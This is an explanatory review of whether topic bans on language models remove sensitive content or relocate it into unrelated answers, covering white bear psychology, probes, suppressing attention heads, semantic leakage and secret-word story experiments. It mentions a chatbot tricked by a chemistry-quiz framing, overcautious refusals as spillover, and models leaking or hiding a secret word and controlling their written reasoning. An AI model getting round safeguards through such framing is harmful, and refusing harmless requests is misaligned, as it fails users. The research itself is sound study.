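# Do topic bans move sensitive content into unrelated answers instead of removing it?

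## What a topic ban is and what would count as relocation

Suppose someone asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The answer might avoid the word "knife" but still describe somebody chopping onions on a cutting board. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) use this example as an illustration in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, but they did not measure it. It reflects a general worry that a prohibited subject may persist and show up in whatever else the model writes.

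A topic ban is any measure meant to stop a model from producing content on a given subject. Some bans address serious risks. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading developers put enhanced safeguards on their new models that year because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Other bans are routine, such as one that keeps a customer-service bot from discussing politics.

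Complaints about bans that go wrong often conflate different problems. For example, three chatbots banned from discussing poisons could each go wrong differently. One still gives out a poison recipe if the user presents the question as a chemistry quiz. Another refuses to discuss rat traps. The third starts mentioning poison in mortgage advice. Only the third case would mean that the ban had moved the content, and there would still need to be evidence that the same chatbot mentions poison less often without the ban.

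### How a model produces text, and how to look inside

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "she sliced the bread with a", most of the probability goes to "knife". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A paragraph takes a hundred or so rounds. An instruction such as "do not mention knives" is added as text near the start, and it can work only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

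Between the text and the probabilities lie the model's layers, a few dozen of them in a typical open model. At each layer, and for each token, the model computes a list of some thousands of numbers. Such a list is a hidden state. Nobody can read one by eye, so researchers use a probe: a simple classifier trained to read from hidden states whether a concept is present. To build a probe for knives, a researcher runs the model on many texts that involve knives and many similar texts that do not, saves the hidden states, and fits one weight for each number in the list. The probe then computes

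score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means "knives", a score near 0 means "no knives". The researcher checks the probe on texts that played no part in the fitting.

A high score during the knife-free kitchen description would show that the calculation contains information about knives, but not that this information changes the output. Some trace of knives is to be expected because the instruction contains the word.

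### Where a ban can act

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a large body of text, so a developer can ban a topic before training by filtering out the documents about it. Later, in safety training, developers shape how the model answers by rewarding it for refusing certain requests or handling them carefully.

Unlearning is also further training, but it is meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge. It uses a forget set, the material the method should remove, and a retain set, the material it should leave intact. The counterpart for image generators is concept erasure, which edits the generator so that it no longer draws a chosen thing.

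The company that runs a chatbot usually puts an instruction in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message. The instruction doesn't change the model itself. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks prohibited content.

Developers seldom rely on only one of these. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a "defence-in-depth" strategy that combines safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the typical stack as a model trained to refuse, with filters on its inputs and outputs. This is sensible engineering, but it makes bans harder to study from outside. When a deployed chatbot brings up a strange subject, several bans and other recent changes by the company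 may be involved, and the transcript does not show which of them contributed.

### Five things a ban can do

Removal means that the model no longer holds the content. No ordinary question elicits it, and a small amount of further training does not restore it. The training condition matters because a model can stop discussing a subject yet need only brief training to discuss it fluently again.

Persistence means that the content is still in the model even though the model no longer gives it when asked. A reworded question or brief retraining can reveal it. A probe can too, though finding a concept in the hidden states falls short of finding, say, a usable recipe.

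An on-topic prompt asks about the banned subject, and an off-topic prompt has nothing to do with it. Relocation means that banned content, or something closely associated with it, appears more often in answers to off-topic prompts than it would without the ban. If the banned subject is knives, a prompt about kitchens is a borderline case, since kitchens do have something to do with knives. A request for a poem about the sea would be a cleaner test.

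Rebound means that the ban makes the banned content itself more likely, or more active inside the model, than it would be without the ban. To measure this, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, take the log probability that a model gives a word after a neutral text and subtract the word's log probability after a matching text that includes "do not mention" and the word. A negative result means the instruction made the word more likely.

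Spillover is the remaining damage a ban does to off-topic answers. The model refuses a harmless request or answers it worse, but the banned content does not appear in the answer. For example, a model banned from discussing violence may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

These can occur together. Relocation normally requires persistence, because a model can hardly leak what it does not have. The exception is a ban given as an instruction, since the instruction itself supplies the banned word. But plenty of knowledge could survive a ban without ever appearing in an answer on an unrelated topic, such as mortgages.

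### The test for relocation

The test is a subtraction:

relocation = rate of banned content in off-topic answers with the ban − rate without the ban, all else equal

A striking transcript adds at most one instance to the rate measured with the ban. Models sometimes mention knives unasked even without a ban, so the researcher needs the rate without the ban to tell whether the ban added anything. The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as a close association. Cutting boards come up in writing about kitchens anyway, and almost any text will contain something from a long enough list of associations.

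The hardest part of testing for relocation is keeping all else equal, and the difficulty depends on the kind of ban. An instruction is easy to test by running the same model on the same prompt without it. For safety training or unlearning, the obvious comparison is the model before that training, but such training tends to change tone, length and willingness to answer at the same time. A fairer comparison is a model given the same amount of further training on something else. Filtering the training data is the hardest to test, because the comparison is a second model trained from scratch on the unfiltered text. An output filter that only blocks text cannot cause relocation, because it either passes an unrelated answer unchanged or stops it.

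Instructions are cheap to test but bring a complication of their own. The sentence "do not mention knives" does two things at once: it puts the word "knives" in front of the model, and it forbids it. The word alone might colour the output. Researchers call it semantic leakage when a word in the prompt shapes the theme or imagery of a text without appearing in it. So the experiment needs two controls, one in which the word is absent and one in which it is present but not forbidden, for instance "you may mention knives or leave them out". With R for the rate of knife-related content, the total effect then splits in two:

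R(forbidden) − R(absent) = [R(present) − R(absent)] + [R(forbidden) − R(present)]

The first bracket is the effect of the word being present, and the second is the effect of the prohibition. An experiment with only the "absent" control measures the sum of these effects and cannot separate them. The measure used by Mann and colleagues has this limit because their neutral text omits the whole instruction, including the word. A control that tells the model to include a knife does not separate the effects either, because that instruction increases the amount of knife content.

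The remedy depends on whether the harm comes from naming the topic or from prohibiting it, even though the output is the same. If naming the topic does the harm, an instruction that avoids naming it might fix the problem, but if the prohibition does, rewording will achieve little.

The numbers also depend on how people use the system. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10,000 on-topic prompts and a million off-topic ones. Without a ban, banned content appears in 80% of the on-topic answers and 0.5% of the off-topic ones. A ban cuts the on-topic rate to 5% and either raises the off-topic rate to 2% or leaves it at 0.5%.

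| Answers with banned content | No ban | Ban, off-topic rate rises | Ban, off-topic rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic (of 10,000) | 8,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Off-topic (of 1,000,000) | 5,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 13,000 | 20,500 | 5,500 |

If the off-topic rate rises, the ban prevents 7,500 mentions but causes 15,000, so the total increases. If the off-topic rate does not rise, the ban succeeds. A developer who tests only on-topic prompts sees a fall from 80% to 5% in both cases, and so cannot tell which one occurred.

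With this mix of prompts, the break-even point is a rise of 0.75 percentage points. A smaller rise is still relocation, but the ban reduces the total. The total is a crude measure of harm, because a stray remark about poison in a mortgage answer does less harm than a working recipe. Small rises are hard to detect. In a test with 200 off-topic prompts, the rates of 0.5% and 2% come to about one answer and about four, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

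### White bears

The idea that a prohibition can bring on what it forbids comes from psychology. *Thought Suppression*, a page from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's laboratory, traces the standard example to Dostoyevsky, who wrote in 1863 about trying not to think of a white bear. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) tested this idea by having 34 students sit alone with a tape recorder and say whatever came to mind, for five minutes at a time. Half first had to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they mentioned it or it came to mind. They then had to spend five minutes trying to think of it. The other half did the tasks in reverse order.

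Students who were trying to suppress the thought of a bear still had it more than once a minute on average. The more famous result is that when these students were then allowed to think about bears for five minutes, they had about 22 bear thoughts, compared with about 16 for students who had thought about bears from the start. They also rang the bell more often as those five minutes passed, while in every other period the ringing slowed down.

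A second experiment repeated this and gave an extra group a single distraction, which was to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. In the five minutes when they had to think of the bear, students who had suppressed the thought without this distraction averaged 34 bear thoughts, and the Volkswagen group averaged 21. Students who did that task before any suppression averaged about 15.

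Wegner and colleagues explained the surge by what they called negative cues. A person trying not to think about the bear looks for something else to think about, such as the light switch. The light switch is dull, so attention drifts back to the task, and the person tries another object. Many objects in the room become faintly linked to the bear because they were used to avoid it, and later they act as reminders. A person who uses only a Volkswagen as a distraction is left with fewer reminders.

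This is the closest human parallel to relocation, in that a forbidden thought becomes attached to unrelated things. But the experiments found rebound and did not measure relocation. When the surge occurred, the students had been told to think of a white bear, which is the equivalent of giving a model an on-topic prompt.

Wegner's *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) sets out a broader account, ironic process theory, in which mental control involves two processes. An operating process takes effort and looks for thoughts that fit the intended state, while a monitoring process takes very little effort and searches for signs of failure. When someone is trying not to think of the bear, the monitoring process has to keep looking for it. The operating process dominates while the person has attention to spare. Under strain it weakens but the monitoring continues, so the person thinks of the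 bear.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 83 effects from 31 studies to test this. They measure each effect as d, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. A positive d means the suppressors had more of the unwanted thought. During suppression, suppressors with nothing else to do had far less of it (d = −1.38), while those under an extra burden, such as memorising a string of digits, had more (d = 0.34). Afterwards there was a small rebound (d = 0.19), but it was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They warn that this correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

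The comparison group matters here as much as it does with models. Wang and colleagues included only studies that compared suppressors with people told to concentrate on the thought, not with people free to think about anything. Suppressors can easily have fewer thoughts of a bear than people concentrating on one, so it is remarkable that suppressors under a mental burden had more. However, few studies tested suppression under such a burden. In *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024) also object that the burdens in these experiments forced people to switch between tasks, which could disrupt suppression even if there is no ironic monitor.

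Other psychologists are even more sceptical. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, notes that the ironic effect is treated as psychological fact although the results are highly inconsistent. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, calculates that 46% of the cases in the 2020 meta-analysis showed the opposite of the predicted rebound, and concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects.

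Niczyporuk contrasts them with think/no-think experiments, in which participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and either recall its partner or keep it out of mind. In a surprise test at the end, they remember the blocked partners worse than partners from pairs they had learned but not seen again before the test. This looks more like the start of removal than a rebound.

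So the human effect is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, and even a well-established effect in people would not by itself show that models behave the same way. Ironic process theory attributes failures of suppression to a shortage of mental effort, whereas a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether or not a ban applies. Mann and colleagues used distracting text between the instruction and the measured word as a substitute for mental load. This is reasonable to try, but a long text may not affect a model the way mental load affects a person.

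*Taming the white bear*, a 2023 study, ties failures of suppression to reactance, the urge to resist an order, but we need not assume that a model has this urge. Negative cues depend on a person forming new, lasting associations. An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so any association it creates ends with the conversation. A model whose training data never contained a subject has nothing about it to suppress.

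Despite the differences between models and people, a model could still relocate content, for reasons that don't apply to people. The forbidden word stays in the input, where it can affect the calculation of every later token. Training that penalises one way of talking about a subject might also make a related way more likely.

The question is easier to test on language models than on people. In the 1987 experiment, one group spent five minutes thinking about the bear at the start of the session and the other group did so after a first task, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference between them. With a language model, a researcher can start two identical copies from the same point and change only the ban.

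## Instructions not to mention a topic: what happens inside the model

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested instructions not to mention a topic, using 17 concepts that included white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm. They wrote 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment" for white bears, and gave the model five versions of each.

| Condition | Text added to "Describe an arctic environment" |
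|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mentioned | An instruction to include a white bear |
| Suppressed | "Do not mention white bear" |
| Indirectly suppressed | A ban on mentioning or alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers" |

They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta. They trained a probe for every concept at every layer, then compared each probe's scores across the versions. They repeated part of the experiment on two other open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

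Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a ban keeps a concept out of the text but not out of the hidden states. At layer 16 of Llama, for example, the average probe score was 0.90 with an instruction to include the concept, 0.83 with a ban and 0.26 with neither. In the strong form of the white bear effect, a concept would be more active under a ban than under a request to include it. They looked for this and did not consistently find it.

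### What the probes were reading

The scores above come from the hidden states at the concept's own words in the prompt, and a probe for white bears should detect something at the words "white bear". The researchers also averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and the prompt with the ban still scored far above the version without the concept. But this average includes the instruction, which names the concept, so it has the same problem in a weaker form.

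At the last token alone, the effect of the ban instead peaked at layer 3 and faded in deeper layers. At the peak, the ban scored 0.67, while the instruction to include the concept scored 0.37, about the same as no mention at all (0.39). Word order may explain this apparent strong white bear effect. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, whereas "Include white bear in the description" does not, and in the early layers a hidden state mostly reflects its own token and the ones nearby.

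The indirect ban was meant to deal with the objection that the probe simply reads the word. It describes the bear without naming it, and the probes still found the concept in all three models. These are average scores across layers:

| Model | Absent | Indirectly suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

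This rules out a probe that responds only to the word itself. It doesn't show that the prohibition matters, because a description of a large white arctic mammal suggests a polar bear with or without a ban. The experiment has no version that describes or names the bear and leaves the model free to mention it or not, so the scores could come entirely from the concept's presence in the prompt.

### What reached the text

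The share of outputs that named the concept was 48% with the instruction to include it, 10% with no instruction and 12% with the unrelated ban. It was zero under both kinds of ban on the concept because the researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban from their analysis of those conditions. They report 375 outputs for the direct ban and 408 for each of the other conditions. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the model named it about 8% of the time under the direct ban, not much less than the 10% with no instruction.

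Ramnauth and Scassellati also scored how similar each output was in meaning to the banned concept. A direct ban raised the score by 0.012 compared with no instruction (d = 0.23), about a tenth of the 0.120 increase from an instruction to include the concept. They interpret the increase under the ban as semantic leakage.

Their own control makes this doubtful. Outputs under the direct ban were 0.0115 *less* similar to the concept than outputs under the unrelated ban, so a ban on flowers moved descriptions of the Arctic further towards bears than a ban on bears did. Any added instruction may change the answer's style in a way that raises the similarity score. The exclusions also complicate this comparison. Outputs that named bears were removed only from the banned conditions, which lowers those averages. A fairer analysis would remove such outputs from every condition.

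Even if the 0.012 result were reliable, we could learn little about relocation from it, because the requests were closely related to the banned concepts. A writer describing the Arctic without bears will still mention ice and seals. When the banned concept was self-harm, the outputs shifted to crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care, which are natural subjects for a careful answer. A request unrelated to the concept would have been a better test.

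### The claim of rebound

Mann and colleagues make the stronger claim that telling a model not to mention a word makes that word more likely. They built ReboundBench, which has 5,000 prompts made from templates. Each prompt gives a topic, forbids one word and ends with at most 1,024 tokens of filler. In one, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep" and the filler is a sentence about cows and pigs. Some filler is related to the topic, some is grammatical but nearly empty of content, and some repeats earlier text.

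The researchers gave these prompts to nine open models, from the small GPT-2 of 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The models did not write any text. Instead, the researchers recorded the probability of the forbidden word at the end of the prompt and converted it to surprisal, which measures in bits how unexpected a word is:

s = −log₂ p

A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Their main measure compares the surprisal after a given amount of filler with the average surprisal after the longest filler:

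Δ = s(longest filler) − s(this filler)

Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 250 right after the instruction and 1 in 1,000 after the longest filler. Then Δ is 2 bits, and Mann and colleagues would call this rebound. They reason that the instruction no longer has an effect by the end of a long filler, so the probability there is the word's normal probability.

However, the effect of mentioning the word also wears off. Language models tend to repeat words that appeared recently (priming), so a harmless sentence such as "I saw some sheep" would probably also raise the chance of "sheep" for a while. The measure can even show rebound when a ban is helping. If naming sheep makes the word eight times as likely and forbidding it halves that likelihood, the word ends up four times as likely as normal. Δ is then 2 bits, compared with 3 bits without the ban.

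Priming could equally explain a difference on their other measure, the comparison with a neutral text described earlier, but the results in their tables use the long-filler measure.

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Summed over all lengths of topic-related filler, rebound was 4.06 for GPT-NeoX-20B and 0.09 for GPT-OSS-20B, two models of similar size. With repetitive filler, GPT-OSS-20B showed no rebound at all. Mann and colleagues suspect the difference is due to GPT-OSS-20B's heavier use of synthetic training data. GPT-NeoX-20B is also a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, so it treats "do not mention sheep" mostly as more text about sheep. This can't fully explain the results, though, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, scored 2.83.

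Measuring in bits also makes small chances look large. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 60,000 has gained about four bits, but a user would still almost never see it.

### The heads that raise and lower a forbidden word

Mann and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information in proportion to those weights. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. The researchers switched off the heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed.

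Some 15 to 20 attention heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that most promoted the forbidden word were in layers 12 to 17, and the strongest heads working against it were in layers 8 to 13. The researchers describe the model as first suppressing the word and then partly undoing that suppression. They tested only this one model and didn't check whether the same heads also promote a word that the prompt names without forbidding. If so, these heads repeat words in general and have no particular link to bans.

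An older experiment gives a clearer view of suppression. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, Meta's model of that year, to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The prompt forbade either the right answer, "California", or a wrong one, such as "Florida". Both versions contain a prohibition, so any difference in the results comes from which word the prompt names and forbids.

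Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour, for example, would become at least 50 to 1 against. If naming a forbidden answer such as "California" also primes it, the prohibition far outweighed the priming. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ban generally makes a word more likely, but the researchers kept only facts that the model could answer correctly, so the odds had plenty of room to fall.

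The researchers divided the model into 1,057 components and transferred the components' outputs from runs with "California" forbidden to runs with "Florida" forbidden. About 35 components were enough to reproduce the full suppression, and 28 of them were attention heads. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word nearly 20% of their attention, compared with less than 1% for the other heads. These heads tend to lower the probability of whatever word they attend to, so the model suppresses the forbidden word by attending to it in the instruction.

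Ramnauth and Scassellati found several middle-layer heads in Llama that attended more to the concept's words under a ban than under an instruction to include them, although the average over all heads was slightly lower under the ban. They interpret the extra attention as a sign that the concept stays active, but one would also expect heads that suppress a forbidden word to attend to it more.

The mechanism can suppress a word that the prompt allows. Wang, Wang and colleagues forbade the irrelevant word "floor" and described the model in its system prompt as an assistant "from California". The probability of the correct answer, "California", fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer. Some of the suppressing heads had attended to the wrong word. This spillover is in a sense the reverse of relocation, because the ban on one word suppressed another.

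### Copying a sentence without thinking of aquariums

The requests so far were all connected to the banned word. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried an unrelated task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers had Claude models copy out a sentence and told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. The models produced the same sentence in both cases, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*.

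The researchers compared the models' hidden states during the copying with a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents the word. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words.

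For leakage, the last layers matter most because the next token comes from there. In the older Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline in the final layer. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded to the baseline and had effectively no influence on the output. A newer model can therefore represent a forbidden word in its middle layers while writing about something else, without any trace of the word in the text. But the task fixed every word of the answer in advance, and a story or an essay involves far more word choices that a faint influence could change.

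Anthropic's researchers went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), with a new way to read hidden states. A probe can pick up traces that never affect the output. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for traces that tend to make the model produce a particular word at some later point. They ran the model on 1,000 texts and calculated how a small change in a hidden state alters the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The average of these effects is a table of numbers, J, and the lens computes

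lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where h is the hidden state, norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for scoring every possible token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the model is, on average, disposed to bring up.

The researchers used this lens to repeat the copying task on three newer Claude models. They tried several wordings of each instruction and, as a control, included prompts that named the concept without any instruction. The probe and rebound studies had no such control. The aquarium experiment did include sentences that merely named the word, but the researchers used them to check whether positive or negative wording alone made a difference.

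| Instruction during copying | How often the concept topped the lens's list |
|---|---|
| No mention of the concept | Almost never |
| Concentrate on the concept | Most often |
| Concept named, no instruction | Nearly as often as with "concentrate" |
| Do not think about the concept | About as often as when only named |
| The concept is irrelevant to the task | Clearly less often than when only named |

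The table describes two of their three tasks, in which the model had to hold in mind an item from a category, such as a citrus fruit, or the answer to a sum. The third task, silently counting characters, gave a different pattern. The researchers call the result for "do not think" a white bear effect, because the concept appears more often than with no instruction. Under the earlier formula for instructions, nearly all of this effect comes from naming the concept rather than prohibiting it, at least in these hidden states.

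The last row may be useful to people who write system prompts. Describing a subject as irrelevant left it less active than forbidding it did, even though both wordings name it. The researchers measured this while the model copied a sentence, so we don't yet know whether the same wording keeps a subject out of free text.

When the trained model was told not to think of a concept, the lens's lists included words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and the word "damn" in 82%, across 40 concepts. Neither appeared when it was told to think of the concept, and both were much rarer in the base model. The researchers tentatively suggest that the trained model registers its own failure to suppress the thought, but the instruction alone might evoke these words.

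### Why a model may need the word it must avoid

Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* shows that a model may need a trace of a banned concept to obey the ban, so such a trace isn't always a fault. The prompts hinted at something without naming it. One hinted at France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country in the description or a country that was *not* in it. The researchers kept the 63 items on which the model did both reliably, and then removed the hinted concept from the model's hidden states.

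Removing "France" from the earlier of the layers where the lens works well left the model able to name France when asked to, but its tendency to name France when it should have avoided it rose about fivefold. Removing another concept of the same type, such as a different country, had a much smaller effect. Removing "France" from later layers made the model less likely to say it, whether it was told to name France or to avoid it, presumably because those layers prepare the model's next words.

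So the early trace was helping the model avoid the word, much as the suppressing heads in Llama 2 have to detect the forbidden word before they can suppress it. A developer who erased every early trace of a banned topic might make the ban less reliable. A high probe score in an early layer is also not enough by itself to warn that the topic will move into unrelated answers. Traces in the late layers are more worrying because they are closer to the output.

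### Forbidden words in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A ban has to hold over hundreds of sentences of this reasoning, and two 2026 studies disagree on whether the ban itself makes the forbidden topic more likely to appear in it.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a way of making training data in which a developer gives a model a question and a good answer, asks it to write the reasoning that connects them, and trains another model on the result. The reasoning may work backwards from the answer, which the second model will not have when it faces new questions. Developers often try to prevent this by telling the first model not to reveal the answer until the end.

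The researchers measured how much the reasoning depended on the answer, using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

dependence = average over tokens of [H(answer hidden) − H(answer visible)]

H is the entropy. The difference is large when the reasoning is much easier to predict with the answer than without it. The experiment used 5,000 examples and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. The results are scaled so that reasoning written without the answer sets the low end and a copy of the answer sets the high end.

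| Instruction | Overlap with the answer's words | Dependence on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 |
| Stronger version, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 |

The ban slightly reduced the use of the answer's words but increased dependence on the answer. Priming alone can't explain the increase, because the answer was in the prompt with or without the ban, so this is the best evidence among these studies that the prohibition itself has an effect. Peng and colleagues attribute the increase to the ironic monitoring that Wegner proposed for people. On this account, the model has to keep checking against the answer to avoid giving it away.

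The researchers did not look inside the model for such monitoring, and there is a simpler possibility. The instruction may make the model write evasively around the answer. Like a riddle, the text would then be harder to predict without the answer, so measured dependence would rise even if the answer were no more active inside the model. Either way, the alternative in the last row, which gave the model a task instead of a prohibition, worked better. The model first wrote an outline of steps such as "calculate the ratio", without the results, and then filled it in.

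The other study, a blog post called *COT control*, reports a pilot experiment with two open reasoning models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each model answered 150 questions under three kinds of prompt: no mention of a forbidden word, an instruction to avoid it, and an instruction to use it repeatedly. When told to avoid the word, Nemotron used it or a synonym in its reasoning on every question, and GPT-OSS avoided both on only 14 of 150. The forbidden words were essential to the questions, as "moles" is to a chemistry question, so this was a much harder test than leaving bears out of a text about the Arctic.

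To look beyond explicit mentions of the forbidden concept, the author replaced them with a placeholder and used a separate program to measure how close each sentence was in meaning to the concept. The question explained about 92% of the variation in closeness for Nemotron and 88% for GPT-OSS. The instruction explained 0.3% and 0.4%, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. When the author compared each question with and without the ban, the differences in closeness centred near zero.

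One result hinted at an effect in the opposite direction. Near the places where a forbidden word slipped out, the reasoning was somewhat closer to the concept under the ban than under the instruction to use the word. The author compares this to the white bear that people think of when told not to. A reader of the post offered a more ordinary explanation: under a ban, the word often slips out while the model is discussing the ban and looking for another way to express the idea, and sentences about avoiding a word are naturally close to it in meaning.

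The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. A ban might leave the reasoning just as close to a subject overall while making the choice of each next word depend more on the hidden answer. The blog's measure was also poorly suited to detecting a pull toward the subject because, as another reader pointed out, any correct reasoning about moles will be close in meaning to "moles", whatever the instruction.

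The author replied that a check with irrelevant forbidden words had shown no dip towards them. It is unclear from the reply whether the prompts banned those words or the author only measured the distance to them. If the prompts did ban them, this small check found no relocation in free text on a subject unrelated to the ban, which is the closest these studies come to testing for it.

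## Forbidden words and unrelated stories

A word in a prompt can steer an answer even when nobody has forbidden the word. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". In another example, the prompt described a man who likes koalas, and the answer gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves.

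The researchers wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control that lacked the extra word, such as "His favorite food is". They checked which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the word, here "koalas". If the word had no influence, the answer to the full prompt would be closer about half the time. It was closer more often than that in all 13 models, and between 70% and 85% of the time for GPT-4o, depending on the similarity measure. Two people who did not know the purpose of the experiment also found leakage when they compared the answers. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than their base versions.

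The effect also appears in longer texts. A story about a child named Coral was set in a coastal town, with seashells and playful dolphins. A request for a recipe to cook in a blue pan produced blueberry pancakes.

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether leakage only reflects a consistent character, such as a koala lover with odd tastes. They used prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. So a word can leak into an unrelated answer just by being in the prompt, and a ban that names its subject puts that word in the prompt.

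### A secret word and a free subject

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested semantic leakage under a ban. They put a secret word in a model's system prompt and instructed the model not to mention or hint at it. They then asked for a short story of five to eight paragraphs on any subject. A second model, usually another copy of the first, read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word, such as "violin". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

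The 15 secret words were five objects, five abstractions such as "patience", and five dull words such as "bracket" and "Tuesday". The researchers report that none of the stories contained its secret word. But when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a woman who finds "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", tightens the strings and draws a bow across them. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. In a separate test, the models had to name the secret word, and they got both "violin" and "lighthouse" on the first guess.

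Holtzman and West also tried a version with no instruction to hide the word, and one with a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. The table shows how often the reader matched the word to the right story.

| Writer | Word given, no order | Do not reveal or hint | Avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
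| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | – | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

Under the ordinary ban, five of the seven models scored between 64% and 79%, and two fell below 50%.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Fifteen words make 105 pairs, and the researchers used each pair four times, with the stories in both orders and each word as the target, for 420 trials per model. But there was apparently only one story per word, so a story that happens to suit its word affects 28 trials. By a rough calculation, a model that leaked nothing could score between about 35% and 65% by luck. The four scores above 70% are outside that range. The scores for Grok, Gemini and GPT-5.4 under the ordinary ban are inside it, although Holtzman and West count all three as significant.

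The leak also appeared, though more weakly, with words that suggest less of a scene. The same four models scored between 60% and 70% with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, such as "consumer" and "panel". Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, better than DeepSeek did, so the leak doesn't depend on a model recognising its own habits.

### The same word without the order

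Removing the order that forbids the word increased the leak for four of the five models tested this way and left it unchanged for Opus. Adding the order lowered the score by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. These results count against relocation, because if forbidding a word pushed it into the story, removing the order should have reduced the leak.

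The earlier formula separates the effect of naming a subject from the effect of prohibiting it. For Llama, mentioning the word raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%, and prohibiting it lowers accuracy by about 20 points. For Opus, mentioning the word adds 28 points and prohibiting it changes nothing. So mentioning the word causes the leak, and the ban either reduces it or has no effect.

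This control has a weakness, though, because a model could reasonably take "Your word is 'violin'", followed by a request for a story, as a writing exercise with the violin as its assigned theme. A more neutral prompt would mention the word in passing, as something the model may use or ignore. The scores would probably then be lower than 97%, and the ban would appear to reduce the leak by less. If they fell below 79%, the ban would be adding to Llama's leak. The results contain no evidence of this, and in Anthropic's copying experiment, which did include a neutral mention, a forbidden concept was about as active as one that the prompt merely named.

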